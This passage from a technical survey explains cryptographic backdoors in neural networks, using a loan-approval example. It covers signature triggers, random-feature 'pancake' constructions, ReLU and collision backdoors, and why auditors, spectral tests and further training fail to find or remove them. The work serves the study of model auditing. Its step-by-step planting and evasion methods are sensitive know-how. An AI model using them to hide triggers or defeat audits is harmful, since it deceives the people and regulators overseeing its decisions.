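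For the backdoor to stay hidden, the auditor also has to start without any triggered inputs, so the firm has to keep them private. Suppose one of the firm's customers passes an approved, triggered application to another applicant's agent. The agent can change one bit of the signature and submit the application again. The signature check now fails, the model falls back to $h$, and the approval may turn into a refusal. This would be good evidence of a weak spot, although natural adversarial examples can be just as sensitive to small changes.

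### Why old triggers do not yield new ones

Even if triggered inputs leak, only the firm can make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Their definition compares two attackers who both have the full model and try to produce a pair of nearby inputs that get different decisions. One of them can also ask Activate for triggered versions of as many inputs as it has time to request, choosing each request based on earlier replies. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with access to Activate, some attacker without it does almost exactly as well.

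Many models have natural adversarial examples, so requiring that nobody can find a new pair would be too strong. The definition therefore compares attackers. It also bars the attacker from returning a triggered input that Activate supplied. Otherwise, the attacker could pair an old triggered application with a slightly different untriggered one and claim that the pair is new.

For the signature backdoor, a new triggered input with a valid signature would be a forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues use a strong form of signature security, in which even a new signature on an old message counts as a forgery. So any new pair the attacker finds must exploit some other weakness in the model.

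The triggered inputs also didn't help in finding that weakness. An attacker who has only the model can generate its own pair of keys and put its own verification key into a copy of the model. It can then sign whatever it likes, so it can do what Activate does and supply the other attacker with triggered inputs for that copy. The pair of inputs that the other attacker finds doesn't rely on a signature, so it also works on the original model, and finding it took no real triggered inputs.

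In the loan case, non-replicability lets the firm charge for every triggered application. A customer who has bought a thousand of them still cannot make another herself. She also cannot lend her signature to a friend, because it covers everything in $w$, including her name, and stops working if anyone changes a digit.

Non-replicability does not establish how much advantage the key gives. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that the 2022 work did not analyse whether an outsider could find equally good adversarial examples without a key. If the lender's model is already vulnerable to such examples, a patient outsider may get some applications approved without the key. The signature is still more useful because it works on every application and produces whichever decision the customer wants.

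### What an inspector with the weights can see

The signature backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who can read the model. In the simplest version, a block containing the verification key runs beside the original network, and a switch at the end selects which output to use. An inspector who recognises the block can conclude that Train did not produce this model, and can restore $h$ by deleting the block.

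It could be hard to recognise, however. Simple threshold units, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough, can carry out any logical calculation, so a network can perform the check with ordinary-looking layers of weights. The check need not add much depth either, because the signer can include a full record of the verification steps in the signature. The network then runs a small test on a few bits for each step, all in parallel, and accepts if every test passes.

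Goldwasser and colleagues also give a four-layer design, based on a signature scheme in which a signature is valid if certain sums equal target values modulo $q$. The first layer multiplies each bit of the message by each bit of the signature. The second adds up these products with fixed weights, subtracts the target values and applies the function $\sin(\pi z/q)$, which is zero exactly when $z$ is a multiple of $q$. The third tests whether each result is close to zero, and the fourth accepts if all of them are. Adding this design to a network that already has four or more layers makes the network wider but no deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues think such a network would look more natural than one with an arbitrary signature checker attached, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. Sine units might also draw attention in an architecture that the lender has to make public.

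Even an inspector who finds the check cannot trigger it. The forger in the earlier proof needs only the verification key to build $\tilde h$, so it could give the inspector the complete backdoored model instead of answering queries. Any input the inspector then found on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ would contain a forged signature. The inspector could therefore be certain that the model has a backdoor but unable to demonstrate a wrong decision. The vendor could also claim that the check is a watermark. Ngo and colleagues suggest several legitimate uses for similar circuits, including checking that a user is authorised and tracing leaked copies, so the claim would not be absurd.

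Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, stress that these results concern extracting a trigger from the model, which is different from recognising a triggered input when it arrives. An inspector who has found the signature check can easily recognise triggered inputs by running the check on every incoming application. The applicants' agents can neither extract the trigger nor recognise triggered inputs, because they do not have the weights. Against them, the firm needs only a backdoor that withstands queries, not one of the more specialised constructions that also withstand inspection.

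### Surviving further training

A lender that receives a model may train it a little more on its own recent loan applications before committing to the weights. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's errors, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The lender might hope that this extra training would damage any undetected backdoor.

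Further training usually won't remove the signature backdoor. The lender's data contain no valid signatures, so the check fails on every example. Small changes to the weights inside the check don't alter that result or affect the loss, at least if the check ends in a suitable unit such as a threshold, so gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged. Ngo and colleagues give a simpler argument for their own design. Its checker is separate from the classifier, so changing only the classifier cannot affect the checker.

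Goldwasser and colleagues go further and prove that someone can rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent does not change it at all. The new network has one extra layer and is only a constant factor larger. It contains three copies of the original, side by side, and a final unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, each 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

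$$v_1+v_2+v_3 \ge \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

The three copies always agree, so the sum is 0 or 3. A change to one weight inside one copy can alter that copy's vote, but then the sum is 1 or 2 and the majority stays the same. The final unit has slack too. Its threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing a decision, and its three coefficients can also move a good way from 1. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output on any input, every entry of the gradient is zero, whatever the loss. A step of size $\eta$ replaces the weights $\mathbf{w}$ by

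$$\mathbf{w}-\eta\nabla\ell(\mathbf{w})=\mathbf{w},$$

and the network stays exactly as it was, however many steps the lender takes.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Its proof needs each copy to output exactly 0 or 1. A unit that jumps between two values has zero slope almost everywhere, even without the copies, which is why people who train networks by gradient descent avoid such units. A lender that ran a few training steps on new data and saw no weights change would know something was wrong, and an inspector would almost certainly notice three identical copies feeding a vote.

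The protection also covers only gradient steps. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight slightly, but large changes to two copies at once can make the vote fail. An owner who spots the design can delete two copies and train the remaining one, although any signature check inside it may still survive for the reason given above. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far backdoors that withstand inspection of the weights could also be made to survive gradient descent.

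## A backdoor that cannot be seen in the weights

An inspector who reads the weights may recognise a signature check, because honest training would not produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a second backdoor that adds nothing to the network. The training firm uses the agreed architecture, algorithm and data, and changes only the source of the random numbers in the first layer. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient auditor can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data.

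Unlike the signature backdoor, this one cannot be detected by the lender's inspectors or by any regulator who can see the weights. A proof of correct training would expose it only if the proof also verified where the random numbers came from.

### A first layer that nobody trains

The honest algorithm here is random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap way to approximate classifiers that compare each new case with past ones. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units, called features. For each feature, the algorithm draws a vector $g$ of Gaussian (bell-curve) random numbers, one for each of the $d$ entries in the input, and a random phase $b$ between 0 and 1. The feature is

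$$\phi(x)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)\bigr),$$

where $\langle g,x\rangle$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The cosine repeats every time the number in the inner brackets rises by 1, so only its fractional part matters.

The algorithm never adjusts $g$ or $b$. It trains only the weights $w_i$ of the last layer, which combine the features into a decision:

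$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Bigr).$$

Here $\mathrm{sgn}$ gives 1 for a positive score, meaning approval, and −1 for a negative one, meaning refusal. The backdoor works with any standard method the firm uses to train the last layer, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

This algorithm suits a dishonest trainer because an inspector expects the first layer to be random. In most networks the training data explain the weights, at least in principle, but this algorithm normally draws the first layer's weights at random, without using the data.

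### Half a period in every feature

The firm first picks the backdoor key, a secret vector $\omega$ in which most entries are zero. It then draws each $g$ so that $\langle g,\omega\rangle$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 3.5 or −1.5. Each $g$ is otherwise Gaussian. To trigger the backdoor, Activate adds $\omega$ to the input.

Suppose that one feature has $\langle g,\omega\rangle=3.5$ and that, for a particular application, $\langle g,x\rangle+b=0.1$. The feature's value is $\cos(2\pi\times 0.1)=0.809$. Adding $\omega$ raises 0.1 to 3.6. The three whole periods change nothing, and the remaining half period turns 0.809 into −0.809. The same happens for any starting value:

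$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g,x+\omega\rangle+b)\bigr)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)+7\pi\bigr)=-\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)\bigr).$$

A network with three features shows the effect on a decision.

| Feature | $\langle g,x\rangle+b$ | $\langle g,\omega\rangle$ | Value before | Value after | Weight $w_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.809 | −0.809 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −1.5 | −0.809 | 0.809 | 0.64 |
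| 3 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.60 |

The change moves the score from −0.48, a refusal, to 0.48, an approval. Reversing every feature reverses the sum, whatever values training gives the weights in the last column. The network therefore has no trigger-checking component for an inspector to find.

The key always reverses the decision, so using it would turn an approval into a denial. The signature backdoor instead produces whichever decision the customer asks for.

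If $\omega$ has $k$ non-zero entries, its length is $2\sqrt{k}$. Goldwasser and colleagues can make $k$ as small as $d^{\epsilon}$ for any fixed $\epsilon$ above zero, so the trigger changes only a small share of a large input.

### Near misses

The inner products are only close to half-integers, so the reversal is slightly imperfect. If $\langle g,\omega\rangle$ is 3.51 instead of 3.5, the feature in the example goes from 0.809 to −0.771 instead of −0.809. Over many features, these errors could add up to more than the score, and the decision would then stay the same.

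Goldwasser and colleagues rule this out with a margin assumption. They scale the last layer's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and assume that the score on every valid input is at least $1/p(m)$ away from zero for some polynomial $p$. The firm can then draw the first layer with a tolerance small enough to keep the total error below the margin. If only some inputs have this margin, the backdoor still works for those. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the other inputs lie so close to the decision boundary that standard methods for finding adversarial examples could deal with them.

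The lender may later convert the network to fixed-point arithmetic for its proof system, which introduces errors of the same kind. With three decimal places and a key of 100 non-zero entries, rounding the first layer typically moves each inner product by about 0.006, too little to stop the backdoor from reversing most refusals. The conversion doesn't help an auditor either. Anyone can round the weights of a network, honest or doctored, so if rounding exposed the difference, the auditor could have found the backdoor by rounding the original weights.

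### What a successful auditor would have solved

Anyone who knows $\omega$ can confirm the backdoor immediately by computing the inner products and checking that they are all near half-integers. An auditor without $\omega$ has to detect that such a direction exists, which is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors.

The original problem, learning with errors, is to solve linear equations whose answers are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is the pair (3, 5) and the arithmetic wraps around at 17. An equation with coefficients 2 and 4 should give $2\times3+4\times5=26$, which wraps to 9, but the published answer might be 10. If the answers were exact, the elimination method taught in school would recover the secret quickly, even with many unknowns. But elimination magnifies the errors until they hide the solution, and nobody knows an efficient alternative for large systems.

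Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with real ones. Each sample consists of a Gaussian vector $g$ and a number

$$z=\langle g,\omega\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

where $e$ is a small Gaussian error and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to tell such samples from pairs in which $z$ is a random number unrelated to $g$. In a closely related problem, the solver sees only vectors for which $z$ happened to be near 0. These vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers at right angles to $\omega$, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. Goldwasser and colleagues keep the vectors with $z$ near 1/2 instead, and the proof of hardness carries over.

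That proof connects the pancakes to lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one of its basic properties is the length of its shortest non-zero vector. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient method for detecting pancakes would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating such quantities in the worst case, meaning on every lattice. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a simpler proof that starts from ordinary learning with errors. It shows that a detector would also yield an algorithm for an ordinary computer.

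Suppose somebody has a successful auditor and is given a set of vectors that are either Gaussian or pancakes. They use the vectors as the first layer of a network, add random phases, train the last layer honestly on any data and hand the finished network to the auditor. The network has exactly the distribution of an honest one if the vectors were Gaussian, and exactly that of the firm's doctored one if they were pancakes, so the auditor's verdict shows which kind they were. Learning with errors also underlies the encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers, so such an auditor would be progress against those too.

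The guarantee depends on $k$, the number of non-zero entries in the key, because the hidden problem has $k$ dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues build the sparse version by drawing samples from the pancake distribution in $k$ dimensions and filling the other positions with ordinary Gaussian numbers, which add no difficulty. A loan form with five fields gives a problem with at most five dimensions, which a computer can solve easily. As with the signature backdoor, the firm needs a richer input, such as a scan of an identity card.

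When there is no error, Bruna and colleagues recover the secret with lattice-basis reduction, an efficient method for finding short vectors. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) notes that similar methods succeed whenever the error is exponentially small. The firm therefore can't place every inner product exactly on a half-integer, and has to leave errors that are small enough for the trigger to work but no smaller than one over a polynomial.

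### Why spectral tests find nothing

A spectral test measures how widely a set of vectors spreads in each direction and looks for a direction with an unusual spread. Such tests can catch some backdoors planted by poisoning, because the poisoned examples leave an extra direction of variation in the network's internal values.

Pancake vectors have almost exactly the same spread as ordinary Gaussian vectors, even along the secret direction. Sorting Gaussian numbers into fine layers is like rounding everyone's height to the nearest centimetre, which barely changes the average height or how much heights vary. The layers are $1/\gamma$ apart, where $\gamma$ is the length of $\omega$ and also the distance that the trigger moves an input. If $\omega$ has 100 non-zero entries, $\gamma$ is 20 and the layers are 0.05 apart, while the vectors spread over several units.

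A difference in spread does exist, but it shrinks exponentially as $\gamma^2$ grows. Bruna and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the secret from the spread alone and show that it runs in about $e^{\gamma^2}$ time. For $\gamma=20$, that is more than $10^{173}$ steps. An auditor of a network with 10,000 features has only 10,000 vectors, enough to estimate the spread in one direction to within about 1.4%.

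Bruna and colleagues also proved that statistical-query methods, which learn about the vectors only through averages of chosen functions, need more than a polynomial number of queries. This lower bound covers many tests besides spectral ones. It excludes lattice-basis reduction, which does not rely on averages and breaks the error-free problem, so the link to lattice problems is stronger evidence than the lower bound alone.

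An auditor with unlimited time could still try one direction after another until the layers appeared.

### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second example with ReLU units, which are far more common in neural networks than cosines. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. In their honest network, each unit applies a ReLU to $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ for a random Gaussian $g_i$. The network averages the results and approves the application if the average exceeds a threshold.

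The dishonest firm again changes only the random vectors. It picks a secret direction $\nu$, a vector of length 1 with few non-zero entries, and draws the $g_i$ with variance $1+\theta$ along $\nu$ and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. To trigger the backdoor, a customer adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the change. This spreads the numbers entering the ReLUs more widely. Since the ReLUs set negative values to zero, the average of their outputs rises, and with a large enough $\lambda$ it crosses the threshold. The backdoor can only turn refusals into approvals, which is all the firm's customers want.

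To find this backdoor, an auditor has to solve sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which means deciding whether a cloud of points spreads slightly more along some unknown direction with few non-zero entries. The difficulty of this problem rests on the planted clique conjecture. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to join each pair of dots in a network of $n$ dots, and then all the dots in a secretly chosen group are joined to one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect the group if it is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. This conjecture concerns randomly generated problems and lacks the worst-case guarantee that supports the cosine version. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) relies on the same assumption and keeps its planted signal below the level that efficient tests are believed to detect.

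Goldwasser and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise the ReLU version, and a quick calculation suggests that its key gives an attacker only a modest advantage. A mean-zero Gaussian number with standard deviation $s$ has an average of about $0.4s$ after a ReLU. For an ordinary input of length 1, the network's average is therefore about 0.40. Adding any vector of length 2 at right angles to the input raises it to 0.89. Adding the secret vector instead, scaled to the same length and with $\theta=1$, raises it to 1.20. An outsider without the key can therefore get more than half of the increase by making the input longer.

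Both versions cover only networks with a single hidden layer whose first layer keeps its random starting values. Most modern networks have many layers, all of which are trained. Goldwasser and colleagues present the constructions as a proof of concept, and nobody has shown that the half-integer pattern would survive if the lender then trained the first layer.

### The backdoor in ordinary software

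The 2022 work contains proofs but no program. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Michael Collins, Ross Gore and colleagues built the cosine version in September 2026 using standard scientific software and no cryptographic tools. They trained their first network, which had 1,200 features, on 6,000 examples. Each input had 64 entries, and the trigger changed 10 of them.

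The backdoored network classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, and a clean one 68.4%. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of decisions, while adding a random false key reversed 48.9%. According to the proof, the real key should always work. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to the near misses described above, which occurred because their program had chosen the loosest tolerance that met its other conditions. With a tighter tolerance, the key reversed at least 99.8% of decisions and the false key still reversed about half.

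They then ran six statistical tests for differences between the backdoored and clean networks, three on the first-layer weights, including a spectral test, and three on the networks' outputs. None found a difference at the 5% significance level. Collins and colleagues repeated the main comparisons at ten settings, with inputs of up to 128 entries and keys of up to 40 non-zero entries. They had expected detection to become easier as the key filled more of the input, but saw no such trend.

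These results confirm that the mechanism works and that planting the backdoor takes only ordinary programming skill. They are weaker evidence that the backdoor is hard to find. The tests check for general departures from a Gaussian distribution, and pancakes would pass most such tests even if a specialised attack could find the key. Collins and colleagues did not try lattice-basis reduction or any other specialised attack. They warn that they chose the sizes for convenience, without evidence that they are cryptographically secure.

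Their control experiment found no difference between two clean networks, which shows that the tests don't often raise false alarms. They also took this as reassurance that the tests had enough power, but to show that the tests could catch a backdoor, they would have needed to run them on one known to be detectable.

### One leaked trigger gives away the key

The same vector $\omega$ triggers the backdoor on every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The firm's first customer could then reverse any other decision or sell the same service. Customers of the signature backdoor learn nothing they can reuse, but an inspector may find the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a single backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

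If $\omega$ leaks, an inspector with the weights can also get close to proving that the backdoor exists. In an honest network, about 2% of features would have an inner product with $\omega$ within 0.01 of a half-integer. The chance that all 1,200 would is about $10^{-2039}$. An applicant's agent can't examine the weights, but it could add the leaked vector to a few applications, submit them and see whether the decisions reverse. If they did, the lender's proofs would show that the committed model produced the reversals.

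Collins and colleagues point out that repeated use of the backdoor might also leave a pattern in stored applications, because the same change would recur in many unrelated ones. But the lender usually sees only the altered version of each application, so it would need a way to work out the original, for example from an earlier application by the same customer.

### Outsiders can do better without the key

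The most serious objection is that someone without the cosine backdoor's key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the firm can make with it. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the adversarial examples made with the key with the best that an outsider can find efficiently. A strength above 1 means that the key holder can make stronger examples than any efficient outsider can. The paper reports that the cosine backdoor has a strength below 1 and credits the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

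When an outsider adds any vector $v$ to the input of an honest network, each feature's position shifts by $\langle g,v\rangle$, which is Gaussian with standard deviation equal to the length of $v$. If $v$ has length 1, the shifts spread over several periods of the cosine, and the new feature values are almost unrelated to the old ones. By this rough calculation, the decision has about an even chance of reversing. An outsider who can run the network therefore needs about two attempts on average to reverse a decision, and each attempt can change a single entry by one unit. By comparison, the firm's key has 100 non-zero entries and length 20. The false keys in the 2026 study reversed about half of all decisions, which is consistent with this estimate.

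The objection doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable, but it weakens one conclusion Goldwasser and colleagues draw from such backdoors, that no efficient auditor can certify a network as free of adversarial examples. That conclusion depends on an honest algorithm whose networks have no adversarial examples. Networks with random cosine features are so sensitive to input changes the size of the trigger that an auditor would have to refuse to certify both honest and backdoored ones.

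The key still has some practical value in the loan case, where outsiders don't have the weights. They would have to submit altered applications one at a time and wait for each decision, and the lender might notice. A customer with the key can expect to succeed on the first application.

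## Backdoors in deep networks that leave almost no statistical trace

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, published in July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa present their own backdoor, which avoids the cosine version's weakness. They prove that nobody without the key can match it in feasible time. It also works in networks with many trained layers. If the first layer shrinks its input enough, an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power does only slightly better than guessing at detecting the backdoor.

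In exchange, the key gives its holder weaker control. The holder can change an input substantially while keeping the output almost the same, but cannot choose the output.

### Collisions instead of reversals

The key is a vector $z$ whose entries are each 1 or −1, and Activate adds it to the input. The model gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x+z$, although every entry of the input has changed. Such a pair of inputs is called a collision.

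A refused applicant gains nothing from this, because $x+z$ will be refused too. An applicant who expects approval could change every entry and still be approved, but coin tosses have already determined the direction of each change, so she can't choose to raise the loan and lower the income.

The harm is easier to see in a model that compares images. Suppose the lender turns each scanned identity card into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and treats two scans with close embeddings as the same card. The key holder can make a second image that differs from the first at every pixel and still matches it. A change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 255 is invisible, but adding $50z$ makes a visible change and works nearly as well, since it only makes the small error 50 times larger. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa list false positives and false negatives in sensitive systems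 as possible harms. They leave open whether a trainer could plant stronger forms of control.

### Three conditions on the network

The first layer must multiply the input by an $m$-by-$n$ matrix $A$ of Gaussian random numbers, and training must not change $A$. Because $m$ is much smaller than $n$, this compresses the input from $n$ numbers to $m$. Engineers already use random matrices to compress data because these matrices roughly preserve the distances within any small set of points chosen beforehand.

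The second condition is that the remaining layers, taken together as a function $g$, neither stretch nor shrink distances much. For some fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, every pair of vectors $u$ and $v$ must satisfy

$$\alpha\|u-v\|\le\|g(u)-g(v)\|\le\beta\|u-v\|.$$

Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, as pixel values are.

The proof needs all three. If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could use school algebra to find a vector that $A$ sends exactly to zero, because there are more unknowns than equations. The upper limit $\beta$ ensures that a collision in the first layer leads to a collision in the output. The lower limit $\alpha$ ensures that an outsider who finds a collision in the whole network has also found one in the first layer, which the proof shows is hard.

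The limit on shrinking excludes many ordinary networks. A ReLU sends every negative number to zero, so collisions are easy to find. The theorem instead uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. Later layers can't compress either, which excludes a classifier that reduces an application to approval or refusal, since any two approved applications then collide. The lender's embedding model could still qualify, with a simple classifier applied to the embedding afterwards. The firm could also plant $z$ underneath a classifier, where it would be just as hard to detect, but the theorem would no longer show that the key gives any advantage.

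These conditions cover far more networks than the random-feature backdoor, which is limited to a single hidden layer. They are also more natural than those of the obfuscation-based constructions, which require even honest models to contain scrambled programs.

### Planting the secret

The firm chooses each entry of $z$ by a coin toss. It then draws each row of the matrix from the usual Gaussian distribution and shifts the row slightly so that its product with $z$ is almost zero.

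For example, take $z=(1,-1,-1,-1)$ and a row that starts as $(0.9,\ 1.3,\ -0.6,\ 0.6)$. Their product is $0.9-1.3+0.6-0.6=-0.4$. The firm spreads the correction evenly by adding $0.1z$, which turns the row into $(1.0,\ 1.2,\ -0.7,\ 0.5)$ and the product into 0. The input $(3,5,2,7)$ now gives 11.1. Adding $z$ makes it $(4,4,1,6)$, which also gives 11.1. Adding $(1,1,1,1)$ instead, a change of the same length, would give 13.1.

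The firm uses the same $z$ for all $m$ rows. Since multiplication by a matrix respects addition,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

and the later layers receive almost identical numbers for the two inputs. With 784 entries, the correction typically moves each weight by about 0.036, while the weights themselves have a standard deviation of 1. Everything after this step, including the data and the weight updates, follows the honest training algorithm.

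The firm draws each product at random from a narrow range, $-\kappa\sqrt n$ to $\kappa\sqrt n$, rather than making it exactly zero. A smaller $\kappa$ gives a tighter collision, and the theorem holds for $\kappa$ down to about $2^{-n/m}$. Below that, the planted matrix starts to look different from an honest one.

### Why the planted matrix looks random

An honest matrix contains sign vectors like $z$ by chance. There are $2^n$ sign vectors, and each has a probability of about $(0.8\kappa)^m$ of making all $m$ products small enough. The expected number of successes is therefore about

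$$2^n(0.8\kappa)^m,$$

which exceeds 1 once $\kappa$ is a little larger than $2^{-n/m}$. An auditor with unlimited time could try every sign vector and find one that works, but this would prove nothing, since an honest matrix would have one as well. The firm has not added a flaw to the network. It has arranged to know about a flaw of a kind that such networks have anyway.

The planted matrices still follow a slightly different distribution. A matrix with 12 suitable sign vectors can arise from 12 different choices of $z$, while a matrix with eight can arise from only eight, so the firm's method favours matrices with many. If $N(A)$ is the number of suitable vectors, the method multiplies the honest probability of each matrix by $N(A)/\mathbb{E}[N]$, where $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is the average over honest matrices. The total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any test can have,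 is then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}-1\right|.$$

If every matrix $A$ had the same number $N(A)$ of suitable vectors, the distance would be zero. Most of the proof shows that $N(A)$ is rarely far from its average.

The number varies because one sign vector's success is slightly correlated with another's. Nearly identical sign vectors tend to succeed or fail together, but such pairs are rare. Most pairs agree in about half their positions, which makes them almost independent. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa were surprised to find that these pairs cause most of the variation, because there are so many of them. The resulting distance is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

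### An auditor's small advantage

This distance shrinks as the first layer compresses more, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. If $m=\sqrt n$, it shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. An auditor's advantage in detecting the cosine and signature backdoors is negligible, but only if the auditor has limited computing power or limited access.

An auditor can get most of the available advantage by summing the squares of the first-layer weights. Without a backdoor, this sum averages $mn$. Planting a backdoor removes nearly all of each row's variation along $z$, which lowers the average by about 1 per row, to about $mn-m$.

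For a 256-by-784 matrix, the total averages 200,704 in honest models and 200,448 in backdoored ones, with a standard deviation of about 634. An auditor who flags every total below the midpoint would flag about 58% of backdoored models and 42% of honest ones, which is weak evidence about a single model. But if the firm had delivered 25 models of this size, the average combined totals for backdoored and honest batches would be two standard deviations apart, and the same rule would flag about 84% of backdoored batches and 16% of honest ones.

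A larger input makes the test much weaker. If the first layer compressed a colour image with 150,528 values to 256 numbers, the auditor would flag 50.6% of backdoored models and 49.4% of honest ones. So the claim of undetectability is more convincing for large, heavily compressed images than for the size the researchers used in their demonstration.

### How much the key is worth

For this backdoor, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa measure strength as the ratio $\delta_1/\delta_0$. Here $\delta_0$ is the largest distance between the outputs on $x$ and $x+z$, for any $x$. An outsider with all the weights may choose any two different inputs, and $\delta_1$ is a distance below which no efficient method will bring their outputs. A strength of 1,000 means that the key holder's worst collision is at least 1,000 times tighter than the best an outsider can find. Ignoring constants and some smaller factors,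 they prove a strength of at least

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\cdot(\beta/\alpha)}.$$

The numerator grows exponentially with the compression. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ measures how unevenly the later layers scale distances, and it can grow quickly with depth. A leaky ReLU with the usual constant of 0.01 may multiply this ratio by 100 at every layer. The numerator can still grow faster. For example, when $m=\sqrt n$ and the depth is $n^{1/4}$, the strength is exponential in $m$.

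The difficulty of finding good sign vectors sets the lower limit on what outsiders can achieve. With a single row, the task is to split a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. For larger matrices, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, explain that solutions exist for $\kappa$ around $2^{-n/m}$, but the best known efficient algorithms reach only about $\sqrt{m/n}$. If the input is 100 times as long as the output, these values are about $10^{-30}$ and 0.1.

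Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that closing most of this gap would solve lattice problems in the worst case. Suppose someone has an efficient method for finding sign vectors and wants a short vector in some lattice. They draw $n$ random points, spread so widely that their positions relative to the lattice are practically uniform, and give these positions to the method as the columns of a matrix. The method returns signs that make the positions nearly cancel. Adding the original points with the same signs gives a vector very close to a lattice point, and this lattice point is closer to the origin than the basis vectors they started with. Repeating this gives shorter and shorter vectors.

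An outsider isn't limited to signs, because the difference between two inputs can have any whole-number entries within the allowed range. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that allowing entries between $-B$ and $B$ improves the best achievable $\kappa$ only by about a factor of $B$. For 8-bit images, this gain is modest compared with an exponential gap.

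The lattice proof works only if the input is much longer than the first layer's output. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open the case where the two lengths grow in proportion, for example when the input is always three times as long.

### Clothes and small matrices

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten categories. A frozen 256-by-784 first layer compressed each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. They trained the later layers to produce embeddings, with a penalty for distorting distances.

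A simple classifier applied to the embeddings classified about 89% of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. To make the backdoor's effect visible, the researchers added a scaled-up $z$. They first made the pictures greyer so the changed pixels would stay within range, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, an ankle boot's embedding was much closer to its altered version's embedding than to another ankle boot's.

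This confirms that a useful network can meet the three conditions and that the collisions work, but not that the backdoor is undetectable at this size. The square root of 256/784 is about 0.57, even before including the logarithmic factor and the unknown constant. A distance of 0.57 would allow a test that flags 78% of backdoored models and 21% of honest ones. The true distance may be much lower, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa leave the precise estimate to future work.

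The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful key at this size either. If we ignore constants, $2^{784/256}$ is about 8 and $\sqrt{256\times784}$ is 448, so the guaranteed strength is about 0.02 before any loss in the later layers. The backdoor might be stronger in practice.

A second experiment tested how well outsiders could find collisions in a single layer. The researchers planted a sign vector in matrices with 100 columns and ran several algorithms that search for competing vectors with entries of −1, 0 and 1. The table gives the length of $Az$, so smaller numbers mean tighter collisions. The last two columns give the best of 100 runs.

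| Size of matrix | Planted vector | Single shortest column | "Cool" algorithm from 2025 | "KernelRound" algorithm from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 100 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 by 100 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 by 100 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector beats the best competitor by a factor of about 200 million to 400 million, which the researchers round to a strength of about a billion. The theorem's formula gives only about 32 for the smallest matrix and less than 1 for the other two.

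The measured strength is much higher because the researchers planted far tighter collisions than the statistical guarantee allows. By a rough calculation, an honest 10-by-100 matrix has less than a $10^{-70}$ chance of containing any sign vector as good as the planted one. An auditor with unlimited time who tried all $2^{100}$ sign vectors would therefore be certain that someone had planted it. So the matrices that produced the strength in the table lack the near-perfect statistical disguise, and no experiment has shown both in the same matrix.

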